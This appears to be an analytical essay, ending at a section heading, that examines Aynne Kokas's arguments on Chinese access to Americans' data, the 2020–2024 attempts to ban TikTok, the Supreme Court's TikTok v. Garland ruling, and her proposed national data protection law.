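# Aynne Kokas on US data privacy law, TikTok and app bans

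## Why Kokas treats personal data as a strategic resource

Aynne Kokas is a professor of media studies at the University of Virginia who writes about media and technology relations between the United States and China. Since 2020, Kokas has argued that the United States needs one national law on how any company may collect, use, share and sell personal data, and that banning Chinese apps one at a time doesn't solve the underlying problem. The best known of those apps is TikTok, the short-video service of the Beijing company ByteDance. Kokas bases this argument on the claim that data about ordinary people, in large enough amounts, is very valuable to a foreign government.

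Kokas holds the C.K. Yen chair at the university's Miller Center for Public Affairs and directs its East Asia Center. Her Miller Center profile, *Aynne Kokas*, lists two books, *Hollywood Made in China* (2017) and *Trafficking Data* (2022). It also lists testimony before the Senate Finance Committee, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China and the U.S. International Trade Commission.

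Both of Kokas's books describe companies adapting to Chinese regulators. Hollywood studios change their films to reach Chinese audiences, and she thinks technology companies behave the same way. In the record of an April 2021 hearing, the Senate Finance Committee's *U.S.-China Relations* (2022), she calls the studios "the canary in the coal mine". She told Coda Story in 2022 that she removed the Chinese messaging app WeChat from her personal phone while researching the second book, because using it meant submitting to the surveillance she was writing about.

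### The argument of *Trafficking Data*

Kokas's *Trafficking Data* opens with an online memorial for the people killed at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Activists in the United States and China held it on Zoom, the American video-call service, and Zoom closed their accounts. According to Bhavna Jaisingh's *When Data becomes Statecraft* (2025), the US Justice Department charged a Zoom employee based in China, while the company, which had more than 700 engineers there, paid no penalty and said it had followed Chinese law. Kokas concludes that a company caught between the two governments tends to obey the one that enforces its rules, according to the Library of Congress's December 2025 summary of the book, *25 for 25, "Trafficking Data"*.

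Kokas calls the wider pattern data trafficking, which means moving people's data across borders for commercial or political gain. Her book defines it more narrowly as the "commercial extraction of consumer data to support a government" outside the legal system that users agreed to (quoted in Chenhao Ye's 2023 review, also titled *Trafficking Data*). In the Coda Story interview, she doesn't require that the data support a government, which makes trafficking much easier to prove. It is enough that someone signs up for TikTok in the United States and the data turns out to have been accessible to people in another country.

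Kokas distinguishes data trafficking from theft because trafficking appears legal. She also distinguishes it from what she calls data migration, the transparent, regulated transfer found in the European Union and Japan, where people can trace their information and ask for its removal. In a review titled *Trafficking Data*, Jing Zeng (2024) notes that Kokas deliberately chose "trafficking" over the neutral "data transfer" because "trafficking" implies coercion and the abuse of vulnerable people.

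Kokas's argument starts with American law. Congress has regulated data sector by sector, and Kokas's usual example is HIPAA, the health privacy law. In a 2022 interview with Mercy Kuo, in *Trafficking Data*, Kokas said that most Americans do not realize HIPAA leaves their health data unprotected abroad, although Chinese laboratories are certified to process tests from the United States. American companies built their fortunes on this limited regulation, using a business model that Kokas calls "surveillance capitalism", a term borrowed from Shoshana Zuboff. Chinese entrepreneurs then copied the model, including its secret algorithms and offshore registration (TikTok is registered in the Cayman Islands).

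So Chinese companies can get Americans' data without hacking anyone. In written answers to the Senate Finance Committee, Kokas listed the lawful routes:

- A Chinese firm operating in the United States gathers the data itself.
- A Chinese firm gets it through a partnership with an American firm.
- A firm of any nationality gathers it in the United States and sells it to a Chinese firm through a data broker agreement. (Data brokers collect personal data from many sources and sell it.)
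- A firm from some third country shares it with a Chinese partner or sells it on.

Banning a Chinese app does nothing about the partners, the brokers or the third-country firms, which is much of Kokas's later argument against bans.

Chinese firms can also buy the company that holds the data. Haier bought GE Appliances, and American kitchens acquired a link to a cloud service run by Baidu, the Chinese search company. Charles Dunst, who reviewed the book in the Council on Foreign Relations' *'How China Is Winning the Battle for Digital Sovereignty'*, thought the dating app Grindr the most telling case. The Chinese firm Kunlun bought 60 percent of Grindr in 2016 and the rest in 2018, and with it records of users' HIV status and sexual preferences. The US government forced a sale in 2020, but nothing in the deal made anyone in China delete data already there. (Kokas's prepared statement to the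 Senate names ByteDance as Grindr's Chinese owner. That is a slip, and the point survives it.)

### What Chinese law lets the state reach

All of this matters more because, Kokas argues, Chinese companies cannot refuse their own government. She attributes this to cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state should control the internet and data within its reach, without foreign interference. She uses "digital sovereignty" for a country's control over its own digital resources, while cyber sovereignty extends to any digital space the country touches.

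Economic policy points the same way. China declared data a "factor of production" in 2020, beside land, labor, capital and technology. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) describes that decision as the point at which data became a strategic resource, for AI, intelligence and the military as well as for growth. (Congress created the commission in 2000 to watch the security side of trade with China.)

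Kokas relies on three legal tools, and the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026) supports some more strongly than others.

Data localization is the requirement to store data inside China. Kokas traces it to the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, and the Congressional Research Service agrees that China has expanded such requirements since 2014. Kokas told Kuo that the law makes operators of critical infrastructure use "Chinese government-run servers", but in her Senate statement she said only that data must stay in China and that firms must submit to government security checks. The Senate version is safer. By Kokas's account, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to government-run servers, but one company's arrangement does not show what the law requires of everyone. Localization also mainly affects data held in China, so it cannot by itself explain how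 Beijing would get data from an American's phone.

The national security data audit comes closer to doing that. In this audit, Chinese authorities review the data that a company under their jurisdiction gathers and stores, a power Kokas attributes to the 2021 Data Security Law. ByteDance is subject to it no matter how strictly TikTok separates its American and Chinese businesses. The Congressional Research Service supports her fairly closely. It reports that in 2021 China introduced security reviews for Chinese firms that list or operate overseas, and that firms must follow Chinese rules where these conflict with American law. The system has grown since. Nigel Cory (2026), a trade consultant who has written about Chinese data rules for years, notes that regulators can open a cybersecurity review on their own initiative, and that since 2025 any firm handling the personal information of more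 than ten million people must audit itself every two years.

The 2020 Hong Kong National Security Law differs from the others because it provides no procedure for obtaining data. As Kokas describes it, the law punishes conduct. It lets China hold people and platforms liable for offenses committed anywhere in the world, and she told Kuo that these include matters of data protection. This gives Beijing leverage over a company with staff or sales in China, which may be enough to make that company hand over data.

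The Congressional Research Service strengthens the case by describing other ways the Chinese state can influence companies. Chinese firms must have a Communist Party committee with the power to attend board meetings. A company backed by China's internet regulator owns 1 percent of the ByteDance unit that holds TikTok's core technology, a stake that comes with a board seat. Chinese security laws compel firms to support the state security authorities.

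The extent of that last duty is disputed. Cory reports the view of Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, that Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law may never have been meant to make companies actively gather information. Cory replies that the wording hardly matters when no independent court can block a request and no rule requires anyone to disclose it. That seems right about the risk, but the lack of disclosure also means that outsiders cannot tell how often the state uses this power. Cory concedes that public evidence does not settle whether China expands its platforms abroad to collect foreign data or merely gains access to it along the way. Kokas's legal argument establishes that the state can reach the data, but not that it has done so.

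### Data and AI

In April 2021 Kokas told senators that Chinese acquisitions of American firms and deals with data brokers let "skills, talent, and data developed in the U.S." serve China's plans for its technology sector, "particularly in data-driven AI". Her prepared statement called the use of American consumer data in Chinese commercial and military AI a risk that was "already omnipresent".

Kokas treats personal data as a strategic resource for two reasons. First, although one person's data is dull, the data of everyone in a state can be used to map a society. Second, Chinese companies can collect data in the United States, but American companies cannot do the same in China. Over time, she told Coda Story, this affects "what types of products you can build".

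Kokas made these arguments before the release of ChatGPT, when the AI most people encountered ranked posts and recognized faces. She does not appear to have revised them since. The Library of Congress summary of December 2025 includes her claim that large data sets are a key requirement for AI, but it summarizes her 2022 book. The 2025 comments on the Miller Center page about TikTok and its rival RedNote concern export controls and data security rules.

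On April 30, 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission heard seven witnesses on China's data strategy. Kokas was not among them, but several discussed which data is worth having, so their testimony is a more current test of her argument.

Diane Staheli, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, emphasized factories over consumer apps in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Staheli described a loop in which Chinese firms release cheap AI models that anyone can adapt, factories and warehouses install them, and the machines generate sensor readings, error logs and records of which tasks succeeded. Developers can train the next models on this data, which a competitor with fewer machines cannot easily reproduce. The testimony discusses consumer apps as a source of data for facial recognition and fine-grained consumer profiling, but in a passage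 about China's own permissive privacy rules that does not mention American users.

They are also absent from *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn listed what China takes to advance its AI: researchers, smuggled chips, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers use to train their own (a technique called distillation). He mentioned purchases from data vendors only as one of China's general methods of acquiring technology.

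Cory's view is closest to Kokas's. Cory wrote that data on shopping habits, social connections and locations from foreign markets helps China develop AI, because language models and recommendation systems improve with more varied data as well as with more data. Cory's main example is Southeast Asia, where Chinese platforms held about half of e-commerce across Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines in 2024. The same reasoning applies to Americans' data. China already has 1.09 billion internet users, so data from foreigners mostly adds variety.

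For robots, though, Cory considers physical data the bottleneck, and no amount of American phone data can replace it. By December 2025 China had announced more than 40 state-funded centers to produce physical data. At one in Hubei province, people operate close to 100 humanoid robots that fold clothes and wipe tables hundreds of times a day.

Joseph Lin (2026), who runs the cyber company Twenty, listed source code, labeled data, specialist texts, evaluation sets and operational records as training inputs. Elsewhere in his testimony, he included apps, data brokers and connected cars among the ways China can acquire data without hacking.

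Consumer app data matters for recommending, profiling and recognizing people, but the witnesses gave more weight to industrial data and to copying American models. Neither Staheli nor Lohn cited a Chinese model that American app data had improved. The best example is probably TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees. Kokas told the Senate that user data went into developing it, and that China put it under export control when the Trump administration tried to force a sale. This supports her point about products better than it supports any claim about military AI.

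The hearing supports Kokas much more clearly on intelligence. Commissioner Chris Slevin, opening the session recorded in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), named foreign-owned apps alongside data breaches and data brokers. He warned that datasets that look harmless apart can be combined to identify and track soldiers, intelligence officers and policymakers. The data Lin listed were locations, contacts, travel patterns, device identifiers, and signs of illness or money trouble. Lin also cited research by Justin Sherman and colleagues at Duke University, who found brokers selling data on US service members. Bulk collection serves both to build a picture of a whole society, which Kokas stresses, and to find the few valuable people inside it, which worries the witnesses more.

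Experts disagreed more sharply about health data. Lin told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's ultimate objective with genomic data is "genetic-level targeting". Lohn, speaking outside his own field, relayed his colleague Steph Batalis's view that targeted bioweapons are not a real risk in this case. Batalis sees a more mundane danger, that a relative's DNA in a database can reveal who an undercover soldier is. Identifying someone this way needs no new science, and the danger fits Kokas's concern about American samples in Chinese laboratories.

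### What reviewers praised and faulted

Dunst called the argument "clear and convincing" in the Council on Foreign Relations review. Zeng admired the range of cases, from farming to Fortnite, and Jaisingh found the chapter on household devices especially forceful. The favorable reviewers also had complaints, and Kokas can answer some of them better than others.

Zeng wanted more evidence of what a rival government would do with Americans' data, and of why that should worry anyone more than the US government holding foreigners' data. Kokas has a partial reply to the first point. In the Coda Story interview she named Hong Kong democracy activists, Uyghurs and Tibetans as groups that already face intensive targeting, and the Zoom affair shows a company acting against people on American soil. But Zoom censored people by closing their accounts, which is a poor example of harm done with a mass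 of consumer data. Neither the Coda Story interview nor the Kuo interview addresses the comparison with the US government. In both, Kokas readily blames American companies but does not mention American intelligence agencies.

Ye, who made the most searching criticisms, wrote that the book does not discuss its method, which makes it hard to judge the evidence for what data trafficking is meant to achieve and what it does achieve. The publisher's description on the Wilson Center's *Trafficking Data* page mentions years of fieldwork in both countries and a large collection of corporate and policy documents, and Kokas told the Senate that the work included a Fulbright year in China. Neither account explains how she chose or weighed her evidence, so Ye's objection stands.

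Ye also faulted Kokas for treating Chinese companies as if they were always at the mercy of the party-state, when the technology giants have evaded and shaped state policy and grown rich from it. Kokas's answer to Kuo is that the companies are compelled. ByteDance cannot leave China because TikTok's sister app, Douyin, makes its money there, and it cannot freely spin off TikTok because Beijing treats the algorithm as a national security asset. ByteDance's managers may want something quite different from what the party wants and still have no way out. This is a good reply about companies, but it is a weaker answer to Ye's related complaint that the Chinese government is not a monolith either. The 2026 testimony supports that complaint. Cory describes a security regulator and a data-development bureau pulling in opposite directions, and Lin urges Americans to think of "an ecosystem rather than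 a single monolithic actor".

Both Ye and Zeng disliked the picture of a contest that one country must lose. Their complaint fits the subtitle, *How China Is Winning the Battle for Digital Sovereignty*, better than it fits the text. Zeng notes that Kokas criticizes talk of a "China threat" and its part in anti-Asian feeling in the opening chapter, and that she recalls the American panic over Japan in the 1980s as a warning. When Coda Story asked why the United States put up so little fight, Kokas suggested a title in which China takes over the digital world and "the U.S. kind of agreed to it".

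The remaining objection is to the remedy Kokas proposes at the end of the book, "data stabilization", a middle course between free-for-all data markets and locking data inside national borders. Jaisingh found it abstract and asked how countries with competing interests would cooperate on it. Dunst doubted that companies would improve their own governance unless the government pushed them. Kokas does not really dispute this. She calls stabilization a "mechanism for managing an overwhelming challenge", and she told Coda Story that the US government should first pass national data rules with real enforcement, while admitting that enforcement would be hard even then.

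## The attempts to ban TikTok from 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, American politicians made three major attempts to force TikTok out of the country or out of Chinese ownership. President Trump tried by executive order in 2020, Senator Marco Rubio proposed a bill in 2022, and Congress passed a law in April 2024. Kokas commented on all three, and each time she agreed that the app was a security risk and called for a data law covering every company.

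### The 2020 executive orders

On August 6, 2020, Trump signed two orders, one against TikTok and one against WeChat. Both relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. They prohibited transactions with the apps' Chinese owners and gave the Commerce Secretary 45 days to define those transactions, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Orders Start Clock Ticking for TikTok and WeChat* (2020). In another order that August, Trump told ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business and any data it had obtained from American users. The Secretary's decision, announced on September 18, required app stores to drop both TikTok and WeChat that Sunday night, as Nakashima, Whalen and Lerman (2020) reported in *U.S. bans WeChat, TikTok as China becomes major focus of election*.

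None of this removed either app. Federal courts blocked the TikTok restrictions for exceeding the president's powers under IEEPA, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Judges also blocked the WeChat ban because of First Amendment concerns, according to The Washington Times (2021). President Biden revoked both August 6 orders in June 2021. ByteDance negotiated with the executive branch over a security agreement through 2021 and 2022, but officials decided its proposal was inadequate.

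Kokas discussed the orders the week after Trump signed them, in UVA Today's *TikTok Ban Underscores the Need for Better Data Legislation, Home and Abroad* (2020). She said that Americans had cause for concern and called TikTok's record on consumer data "terrible". The Federal Trade Commission had already fined the company for violating children's privacy, plaintiffs had accused it in lawsuits of sending sensitive data to China, and security researchers had found censorship on the app. TikTok defended itself by saying that it stored its data in the United States and Singapore. Kokas pointed out that its engineers worked in Beijing and needed access to user data, which makes the servers' location much less reassuring.

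Kokas thought Google and Facebook posed similar risks in some ways, since they also gather huge amounts of data. But American companies can resist their government's requests for that data, while Chinese national security laws leave Chinese firms without "the same tools to push back". She also mentioned censorship and misinformation, and the unfairness of letting ByteDance grow in America while Beijing kept Google and Facebook out of China, none of which a data protection law would fix.

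Kokas expected the WeChat order to do more damage than the TikTok one. Microsoft was in talks to buy TikTok, but Tencent would never sell WeChat. An estimated 19 million people in the United States used WeChat, and it was central to doing business with China. Kokas also wondered how the US government would enforce the order, since it has no equivalent of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

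That summer Kokas also wrote in the Washington Post about data leaving the country, using Zoom as her example of a company outside entertainment. She told UVA Today that Zoom's operations in China also leave it open to Chinese data audits. She urged readers to press their members of Congress for comprehensive data security legislation. She didn't call the orders a mistake, and she opposed bans outright only later.

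### Rubio's bill

Kokas was blunter in November 2022, shortly after FBI Director Christopher Wray told lawmakers that China could use TikTok to influence users or control their devices. She told NPR, in an interview carried in Connecticut Public's *FBI says China could use TikTok to spy on Americans*, that it was "almost nonsensical to ban just one" app when Chinese firms had links to platforms in farming, communications and gaming. She called it "a game of whack-a-mole". She also explained the risk from TikTok itself, which shares data with ByteDance, a company that Chinese authorities can subject to a national security data audit.

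She was responding to a bill that Rubio and Representative Mike Gallagher had announced in a Washington Post op-ed that month, according to iHeart's *Florida Senator Marco Rubio introduces legislation to ban TikTok in America* (2022). The U.S. Senate's *ANTI-SOCIAL CCP Act* would have required the president, 30 days after enactment, to use IEEPA to block all transactions in the property of the companies it covered. It would also have exempted the president from IEEPA's rule against restricting the flow of information, a rule that is an obstacle to using that law against a social media app.

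It was broader than a ban on one app. Besides naming TikTok and ByteDance, the bill covered any social media company with more than a million monthly users that met one of four tests, which Sherman (2022), in *New Bill Proposes Banning TikTok in the U.S*, set out:

- The company had its base in a "country of concern", such as China or Russia.
- That country, or an entity tied to it, held at least 10 percent of the voting shares.
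- The company used algorithms under that country's control.
- That country could substantially influence its data sharing or content moderation.

Kokas understandably missed this, since she spoke almost four weeks before the sponsors formally introduced the bill on December 13. A narrower version of her point still holds, because the bill would not have covered farm technology, and Sherman was unsure whether it covered even WeChat.

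Sherman, whose research on data brokers came up at the 2026 hearing on China's data strategy, agreed with Kokas about data. Even after a ban, China could still buy Americans' information from brokers, or collect it through the ready-made software inside other apps and the networks that auction online ads. But Sherman thought a ban would reduce the separate risk of propaganda and censorship, because no other Chinese platform had TikTok's reach in America. Kokas did not make this distinction. "Whack-a-mole" is a good description of banning apps to protect data, but a much worse one of trying to control who runs the country's most influential video feed.

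### The divest-or-ban law

The third attempt succeeded. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act passed the House by 352 to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18, and Biden signed it on April 24, 2024. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids app stores to distribute or update TikTok and hosting companies to support it, but it doesn't punish people for using the app. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each American user who gets access as a result of a violation. With 170 million users, the maximum penalty is $850 billion.

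ByteDance had 270 days, until January 19, 2025, to escape the ban through a qualified divestiture. The president must determine two things about such a sale:

- A foreign adversary no longer controls the app. (The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.)
- The American business has no operational relationship with any former affiliate that a foreign adversary still controls. This rules out cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

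The second condition is strict enough that a buyer relying on ByteDance's engineers to run the algorithm would fail it even if every shareholder were American. But the test does not require anyone to delete data that has already reached China, so it has the same gap as the Grindr sale.

The law also lets the president add other apps if they are run by a company that a foreign adversary controls, let users post and view content, and have more than a million monthly users. The president must first find that the app poses a significant threat to national security, after a public notice and a report to Congress. Apps mainly for product or travel reviews are exempt. The law doesn't cover many of the things Kokas worries about, such as connected kitchens and medical laboratories, because people don't post content on them.

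Kokas criticized the House version of the bill in *Why a TikTok ban isn't what we need*, published in the Los Angeles Times on March 29, 2024. She thought the Senate might take months over it, but the senators took less than four weeks.

Kokas mainly objected that the House had treated a failure of American regulation as a foreign policy threat. She said American regulators wait for a technology to cause problems before acting, while Japan and some European countries try to anticipate them. This approach seemed safe enough while the United States dominated the industry, but TikTok exposed the "regulatory vacuum" it had left. Kokas thought the app might be less worrying if Congress had already protected consumer data, and she wanted rules for every firm operating in the country.

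Kokas knew that the bill could reach other apps, and how it did so troubled her most. Its definition of foreign control included anyone "subject to the direction or control of a foreign person or entity", and she complained that the bill never explained which kinds of influence counted. She feared a subjective system that encouraged "targeting based on national origin and passports". She argued that it would put off talented foreigners and send a bad message after the rise in anti-Asian discrimination and the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ended after controversy over its scrutiny of Chinese academics.

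Kokas was right that the wording is vague, and Congress never fixed it. Both the House-passed text (U.S. Congress, *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*) and the final law contain the same clause without defining "direction or control". The explanation in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) repeats the phrase without explaining it.

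However, her quotation leaves out the end of the clause, which limits it to a foreign person or entity "described in subparagraph (A) or (B)". Those subparagraphs cover foreign persons and companies based in one of the four adversary countries, and firms in which they own at least 20 percent. The test therefore depends on where a person lives or a company is based, not on citizenship. An engineer from Shanghai who has settled in California does not make an employer foreign-controlled just by working for it. The definition applies to companies, and nobody can use the law against an individual user.

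A president could still cite a founder's relatives or old job in China as proof of "direction," because the text sets no standard of evidence. The phrase might do more harm in the companion law that Congress passed in the same package, which bars data brokers from giving Americans' sensitive data to entities that a foreign adversary controls. Under that law, a private broker must decide who is under Chinese direction and risks a penalty for a mistake. A cautious broker might turn away customers with Chinese names. Kokas did not make this argument. Her op-ed does not mention the companion law, although that law addresses one of the lawful routes for data to reach China that she had listed for the Senate.

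### The case for the law

None of the law's defenders answers Kokas by name, but one of them, Frank Pallone, started from her position. At the March 7, 2024 hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Legislation to Protect American Data and National Security from Foreign Adversaries* (2024), Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called comprehensive national privacy protection "the answer to this problem" of data brokers selling Americans' information. He argued that Congress should still do what it could now while it worked on a privacy law. He was sympathetic to the TikTok bill but complained, with good reason, about the rush. The committee opened the hearing at 10:05 a.m., went into a classified session at 10:21, and approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day.

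Pallone's reply is hard to rebut, because a forced sale and a privacy law are compatible. Kokas could say that they compete for attention, and that the popularity of acting against China lets Congress keep avoiding the harder job of passing a privacy law. That may be true, but it's an argument for passing the privacy law as well.

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put more weight on ownership, and the committee developed the point in its report on the bill. Under Project Texas, which TikTok had proposed, a trusted third party would hold American users' data in the United States, but the algorithm, the source code and the engineers who worked on them would have stayed in China. Those engineers would still have needed American data to update the algorithm, and they could have written hidden weaknesses into the app.

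Rules about data work only if the company can obey them, and Kokas herself explained in 2020 why Chinese firms struggle to refuse their government. Her account of Chinese law is therefore one of the better arguments for changing TikTok's owner.

The committee also had some evidence of misuse. Rodgers told the hearing that the Justice Department was investigating ByteDance for surveilling American journalists, and the committee's report cites news coverage that TikTok had kept creators' Social Security numbers on servers in China. These cases show that data was accessible and that the company could not be trusted with it, but they do not show that the Chinese government took any.

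A privacy law also doesn't regulate the recommendation algorithm. TikTok could follow the strictest data rules and still suppress videos about the Uyghurs or promote videos that divide Americans, and users would have no good way to tell. Pallone compared social media companies to broadcasters. The United States has long limited foreign investment in radio and television licenses, originally to keep foreign propaganda off the air in wartime.

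The biggest gap in Kokas's position is its failure to address control of TikTok's algorithm. She raised censorship and misinformation in 2020, but her 2024 op-ed presents the bill as a response to data access and never discusses the algorithm. Strict limits on data might make the feed a little less persuasive, since it would use less information about each viewer, but they would not stop TikTok's owner from deciding what to promote.

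The evidence for manipulation is mostly about what China could do. The closest the committee's report comes to an actual case is a State Department finding about an internal ByteDance list. The list, current as of late 2020, identified people the company had probably blocked or restricted on its platforms, including TikTok, for reasons such as advocating Uyghur independence.

### TikTok v. Garland

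TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. On January 17, 2025, a week after hearing the case, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The challengers had complained that Congress singled out one company and had milder remedies available, and both complaints were close to Kokas's.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then used intermediate scrutiny. A law meets this standard if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

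On the first complaint, the justices accepted that collecting data is common practice but held that TikTok's size and its exposure to a foreign adversary's control justified treating it differently. The challengers objected that the law ignored other apps just as capable of collecting Americans' data, and the Court answered that the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". It also stressed that the ruling was narrow and that a law against any other company would need its own analysis.

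The challengers proposed milder remedies, including disclosure requirements, limits on data sharing and the security agreement that ByteDance had negotiated. They also pointed to a comprehensive privacy law for all social media platforms, according to Communications of the ACM's *The TikTok Ban and Its Consequences*. That is roughly what Kokas wants. The Court held that the government need not choose the least restrictive option, and it deferred to the judgment of Congress and the executive branch without finding that these remedies would fail.

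Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion agreeing with the result, considered whether alternatives to a ban would work. He reasoned that warning users would not protect the people in their contact lists, who had not agreed to share their data. Congress could make it a crime for TikTok's American staff to send data abroad, but he thought Chinese agents would not fear American penalties. The software was also so large and complex that investigators might never detect a violation, and effective enforcement might require the US government to monitor Americans' data itself.

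This is the best reply to Kokas in the case, and she has partly conceded it by admitting that national data rules would be hard to enforce. It is less effective against a law that limits how much data companies collect, an option Gorsuch did not discuss.

Gorsuch also came close to making Kokas's whack-a-mole argument. He didn't know whether the law would work, because China might "replace one lost surveillance application with another". But the justices were deciding whether Congress was allowed to pass the law, so the ruling doesn't settle Kokas's question of whether it was a good idea. The ruling also didn't test the "direction or control" wording, because the law names ByteDance and TikTok.

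The government had also defended the law as protection against covert manipulation of the algorithm. A federal appeals court had accepted that argument, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on it, finding that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone. Gorsuch openly criticized the argument, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court therefore upheld the law on data collection grounds, where Kokas's doubts about bans are strongest, without endorsing the manipulation argument, which she has the most trouble answering.

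### The free speech critics

Civil liberties groups had opposed the bans from the beginning, for different reasons than Kokas. In *Don't Ban TikTok and WeChat*, written about the 2020 orders, the ACLU argued that punishing people for using the apps would violate their freedoms of expression and association, and that privacy was not the real motive. Kokas objects that a ban protects too little data, but many of these critics would have serious objections even to a ban that protected all of it.

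The question of motive came up again in 2024. Some members of Congress had objected to pro-Palestinian videos on TikTok. In *So, Are We Gonna Ban TikTok, Or…?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2025) reported that Gallagher later said the bill "was dead" until the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the antisemitic content that followed on the app. Lyons therefore doubted that Congress would have passed the law over data alone. Like Kokas, he accepted that TikTok's data might have intelligence value, but he thought the government had never proved that only a ban would protect it.

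In *SCOTUS failed to address whether Chinese access to TikTok data is real*, Chemerinsky (2025), the dean of Berkeley's law school, wanted the Court to explain what China could learn from TikTok and how that would hurt the United States, and doubted that China's knowing how many people had watched a dance video put anyone in danger. This understates the evidence in the record, which included reports of TikTok collecting precise locations, phone contacts and private messages. But the Court did not identify any actual harm, and it acknowledged that China might not yet have used ByteDance to get Americans' data. The criticism also applies to Kokas, because she accepts a risk that Chemerinsky wants proven.

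Evelyn Douek and Jameel Jaffer, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, hold a view closer to Kokas's. They note that privacy and security experts had told the Court that a ban would not meaningfully limit China's ability to collect Americans' data. They worry more about the American government. A president who can shut down a platform by deciding to enforce the law has great influence over what it publishes, and they think this danger grew once Trump began suspending enforcement in January 2025. Kokas did not raise this concern in her op-ed.

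None of these critics mentions Kokas either. The ruling they dislike could still help her cause. The Court had previously used the First Amendment to strike down privacy laws, and the column in Communications of the ACM calls the Court's respect for the privacy of bulk data the best news privacy advocates had received from the justices in years. It's hard to say how far that would apply to a law covering American companies, since so much of the opinion depends on China.

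## The data protection law Kokas proposes instead

Kokas has described the law she wants in pieces, mostly in testimony to Congress in 2021 and 2023 and in her 2024 op-ed. She is clearer about what it should achieve than about the rules it should contain.

In *U.S. Responses to China's Influence Operations*, Kokas (2018) gave a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee six recommendations for limiting Chinese influence on Hollywood, none of which concerned personal data. Several would have kept Chinese money out, such as a ban on state-owned media investment from any country that broke its World Trade Organization commitments on film and television. These recommendations targeted foreign governments and investors, and her later data proposals kept some of that approach.

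### What Kokas asked Congress for

In April 2021 Kokas urged the Senate Finance Committee to support a national privacy framework covering every sector, so that consumer data would not flow to "non-allied countries". She also wanted companies to report how and when they share data with third parties. She backed the Protecting Americans' Data From Foreign Surveillance Act, a bill to restrict exports of personal data, and wanted the United States to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that includes rules on data.

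She was more cautious about export restrictions in her written answers after the hearing. She wrote that tracking where data goes is "expensive and unwieldy" if all the government does is stop its movement. Most countries trade with both the United States and China, and she named Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as digital "swing states" whose weak oversight makes them a problem. She therefore asked for limits on the types of data that any company can collect, and for better notice to consumers. The limits are the best idea in the proposal, because nobody can sell, steal or demand data that a company never collected.

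Her list was longer by July 2023, when she testified at the hearing recorded in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Corporate Complicity* (2023). She recommended that Congress:

- align American rules on sending data abroad with those of the European Union and Japan, and join the CPTPP;
- build a national privacy framework, still aimed at keeping data from "non-allied countries";
- harmonize state rules through federal legislation, possibly with guidance and grants for the states;
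- regulate data brokers, starting with bills such as the Protecting Military Servicemembers' Data Act;
- make publicly traded companies tell the Securities and Exchange Commission how, when and where they share data, and look for ways to get similar reports from private ones;
- take a more precautionary approach to new technology, beginning with the RESTRICT Act;
- create a "national security data privacy monitor";
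- work more closely with other democracies on technology, and pay for more teaching about China.

The RESTRICT Act, an odd item on this list, would have let the Commerce Secretary review and block technology deals involving companies from China and other adversary countries. Its sponsors presented it as a way to deal with TikTok, and Kokas called it "an important first step". Eight months later she objected to the subjective test in the House's TikTok bill, but didn't explain why she had earlier supported giving officials so much discretion.

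The 2023 hearing also shows why she wants regulation and not just better-informed users. Kokas teaches a class called "The Data Ethics of TikTok", and she told the commission that her students read the app's terms of service, get depressed and stay on TikTok anyway. She did not think 18-year-olds should have to make these decisions alone.

Besides rules for every firm, Kokas proposed measures that don't need a law in the Los Angeles Times in 2024. Investors could get ratings of companies' data security, like the ones that already exist for environmental practices. Industry could develop a security standard like Energy Star, the label for energy-efficient appliances. Schools and libraries could teach people to think more critically about how companies use their data, and more money for in-person communities might make people less dependent on online life.

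These would be useful additions but weak substitutes for a law. A laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, and the buyer saves money by choosing an efficient one. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether a company's engineers in Beijing can open an American's file. Investors' ratings would have the same problem unless companies had to disclose where they keep data and who can see it, which is roughly what Kokas wanted them to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

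### What the proposal leaves open

The most important thing Kokas leaves out is which data companies should stop collecting. A law could forbid companies to collect any data their services don't need, or it could let them collect whatever they mention in a privacy policy. Both laws would apply to every firm in every sector, but only the first would greatly reduce the data available to China.

She also doesn't say whether the Federal Trade Commission, the states or a new agency would enforce the law, and she never defines the powers of her "monitor". She doesn't say anywhere in her testimony or the op-ed whether people could sue a company that broke the rules.

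It is unclear whether Kokas wants a federal law to replace state laws. "Harmonize" suggests one national standard, and in the op-ed she complained that state laws vary widely. But guidance and grants for state data security programs would make little sense if Congress meant to replace the states' rules entirely. Congress has fought over this issue for years, so a proposal that doesn't settle it needs more work before it could become a bill.

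### Rules for every company, or rules against China?

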